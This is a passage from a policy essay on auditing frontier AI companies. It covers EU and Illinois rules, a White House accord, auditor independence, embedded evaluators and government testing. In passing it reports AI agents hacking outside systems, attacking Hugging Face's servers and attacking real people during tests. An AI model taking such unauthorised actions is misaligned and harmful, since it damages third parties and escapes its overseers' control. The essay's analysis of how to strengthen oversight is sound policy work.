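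European evaluators mainly examine the model and its risks, which makes them more likely than Illinois auditors to discover a dangerous capability. Illinois auditors mainly check whether the company followed the rules, so they are more likely to find that managers ignored such a capability. Neither group issues a safety certificate. In Europe, the developer includes the evaluator's results in its own assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

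The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times Illinois's maximum penalty for one violation. A fine that large can influence a company even if the Commission never imposes it, but only if the company believes officials could detect a violation.

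### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that President Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

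1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that someone acts on them.

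Banks organise their risk management in a similar way, so that anyone who wants to ignore a warning has to get past several other people. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer should make such warnings harder to ignore, provided the committee hears about them.

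The accord improves on the Illinois act in one respect by having auditors assess whether a company's controls work. A company could not satisfy an honest auditor just by following a weak policy. The accord's audit provision also takes effect about a year earlier. But the accord is voluntary, and none of its four layers requires publishing the auditor's findings. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

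In December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The agreed dates don't include a deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

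Oddly, each company will hire an auditor a month before it has to set the standards the auditor will use, and possibly before the board committee has met. A company could use the month well by asking the auditor to criticise the draft standards. But an auditor who helps to write the standards or design the controls will later have to judge some of its own work.

The accord also does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out. Desai heads a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter professional requirements, but the criticism is correct. Under the December commitments, one company could give a large team six months with its unreleased models, another could pay a consultant to review a slide presentation, and both could announce that they had hired an auditor.

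### Who chooses and pays

Auditors have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Illinois prohibits the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor still knows the company can hire someone else next year.

This pressure is stronger in AI than in accounting because AI auditors have so few potential clients. An accounting firm with 1,000 clients of equal size loses 0.1% of its income if one leaves. An AI auditor whose only clients were the six signatories, each paying the same amount, would lose 17%. Large consulting firms are less exposed, but many have a different conflict of interest because they sell services built on AI models. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, announced a partnership with Anthropic in 2025 to bring Claude to business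 customers.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud became public. The Transparency Coalition cites this example to argue that reputation keeps auditors honest, but Andersen approved the accounts despite having that reputation to lose, and its collapse did not help the investors who had relied on them. In response, Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to supervise auditors and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers. The board committees in the White House accord could also choose auditors, but the published commitments do not require it.

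An experiment on pollution suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

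The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. An emissions measurement is also far easier to repeat than an AI audit, because the factory has a legal limit and the same instrument can be used again. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that private auditors can do honest work if the client does not choose them. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running the act. It could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself.

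METR refuses payment for its evaluations. It depends on donors for money and on the companies it evaluates for access, which a company can withdraw more easily than it can break a contract. An auditor would be in a stronger position than METR if it had a contract, a legal right to see the evidence, and a fee that the company does not control.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has also written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It could prevent companies from turning to a more accommodating evaluator, but only if nearly all evaluators refused to work on worse terms. A consulting firm that has not adopted the standard could still take the work. Governments could make the standard much stronger by accepting only audits that meet it.

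Desai suggests further safeguards from other kinds of auditing, such as disclosing commercial relationships before work begins and having outsiders review the quality of an auditor's work. Disclosure is easy, but it mainly helps readers who can compare several audits. Quality review takes more work and is probably more useful, because it lets someone other than the client judge whether an audit was careful or just suited the client.

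### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to stronger independent assessment. The following month, Anthropic began giving a METR team the same access as employees. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. The aim is for them to understand the company's systems about as well as the company does.

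Evaluators embedded in an AI company can learn things that no one thought to write down. A visiting auditor sees the results of a test, but an embedded evaluator may also hear that the team had two days to run it, or that a manager overruled an engineer's objection. Embedded evaluators can also see changes as they happen, whereas a yearly audit would miss them for months.

The same closeness can weaken evaluators' judgement. Those who work beside a team every day may come to share its view of which risks are serious, and may not want to embarrass colleagues they like. Some will hope for a job at the company. Even honest evaluators may be influenced in these ways without noticing. Organisations can reduce the risk by rotating evaluators after a fixed period, barring them from joining the company soon afterwards, and having a second team that has never worked there review their conclusions.

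Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company because even a tiny stake could be worth a lot of money. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million, more than most auditors could earn in a career.

Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. That condition is harder to meet because every embedded evaluator depends on the company for access. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The main reason for doubt is that Anthropic designed the arrangement, selected the evaluators and can change its mind. A clear test would be whether METR could publish a conclusion damaging to Anthropic and keep its access.

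Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July, is among the organisations in early discussions with Anthropic. It has experience of what a misbehaving agent can do to a company's servers and has no obvious reason to be lenient. But it distributes open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's, so it might have a reason to be harsh. An evaluator with a known bias can still be valuable if other evaluators have different biases.

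### Too few auditors

The laws and pledges depend on having enough qualified people. METR's 2026 study of AI progress at Anthropic needed about two and a half full-time staff, even though it dealt with one main question. Running similar studies at all six signatories at the same time would need about 15 people. A full audit would also need specialists in biology, hacking, information security and corporate governance, and AI companies compete to hire the same people.

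*Trust but Verify* illustrates how small this field is. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published the report in November 2026, one of its 13 authors had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its five advisers had joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly. But if the same people write the policies, enforce them and work for the companies, it is hard to find an expert with no connection to an auditor's client. A ban on holding equity makes it harder, because many of the best candidates used to work at an AI company and still own shares in it.

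Illinois's definition of competence allows for the shortage of qualified auditors. An auditing firm needs experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm can qualify by hiring specialists for the job. This is a sensible way to combine two skills that few people have, since accountants know how to test whether staff follow a policy and AI researchers know how a test can mislead. But the accountants could end up signing conclusions they do not fully understand. New auditors will take time to train, and Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

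### Whether a finding changes anything

An audit reduces risk only if someone acts on its findings. Companies make some changes after outside reviews. OpenAI reported adopting half of the recommendations on its gpt-oss tests, and Anthropic corrected its 2025 sabotage report after questions from METR. But these were changes to tests and documents, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if an auditor advised against releasing a model that had cost billions to build.

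Neither Illinois law nor the accord gives the auditor the power to stop a release. In Illinois, the auditor describes each material violation and may recommend improvements. The attorney general can then sue. Because the audit is annual, it may well come after the release. The accord relies on the board committee, which has more power than any auditor because directors can order a delay or replace the chief executive. But directors answer to shareholders, who may lose a lot of money if a release is delayed.

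Laws and pledges could usefully require the company to state publicly, within a fixed time, which recommendations it accepted, what it had done about them, and why it rejected the others. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss. With such a requirement, outsiders could see whether companies ever make difficult changes after an audit or only easy ones, and researchers could start to measure how much audits achieve.

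### Government testers or private auditors

Government testers do not need the company's fees, and a law can give them access that a company cannot refuse. They can also use secret information about weapons, while a private auditor may not know which detail in a model's answer would give an attacker the missing step. If they find an urgent danger, they can tell the officials responsible for dealing with it.

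The advantages of government testing depend on legal powers and political support. The UK AI Security Institute has government backing, but Anthropic could still decline to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Governments also have conflicts of interest. According to Basu, Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, so officials in his administration may not want to delay a leading American model. Government testers can also make serious mistakes. During the institute's own tests, its agents attacked real people and organisations.

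Private auditors can pay higher salaries than governments can, work in several countries and specialise. They also continue to work when a government changes its policy. If one team misses a problem, a rival with different methods may find it, whereas a single government laboratory could repeat a mistake for years. The great weakness of private auditors is that they depend on their clients, and competition can make this worse if companies choose the most lenient auditor.

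The Gujarat experiment suggests that governments can combine private auditors with public oversight. Private auditors took the measurements, while a third party assigned them, paid them and checked a sample of their work. In AI, a public body could fill that third-party role for most audits and have its own staff run the few tests that need secret knowledge, such as those for biological and nuclear weapons. To try this, Illinois would have to amend its act to change who selects the auditor, who pays, and whether the state receives the full report.
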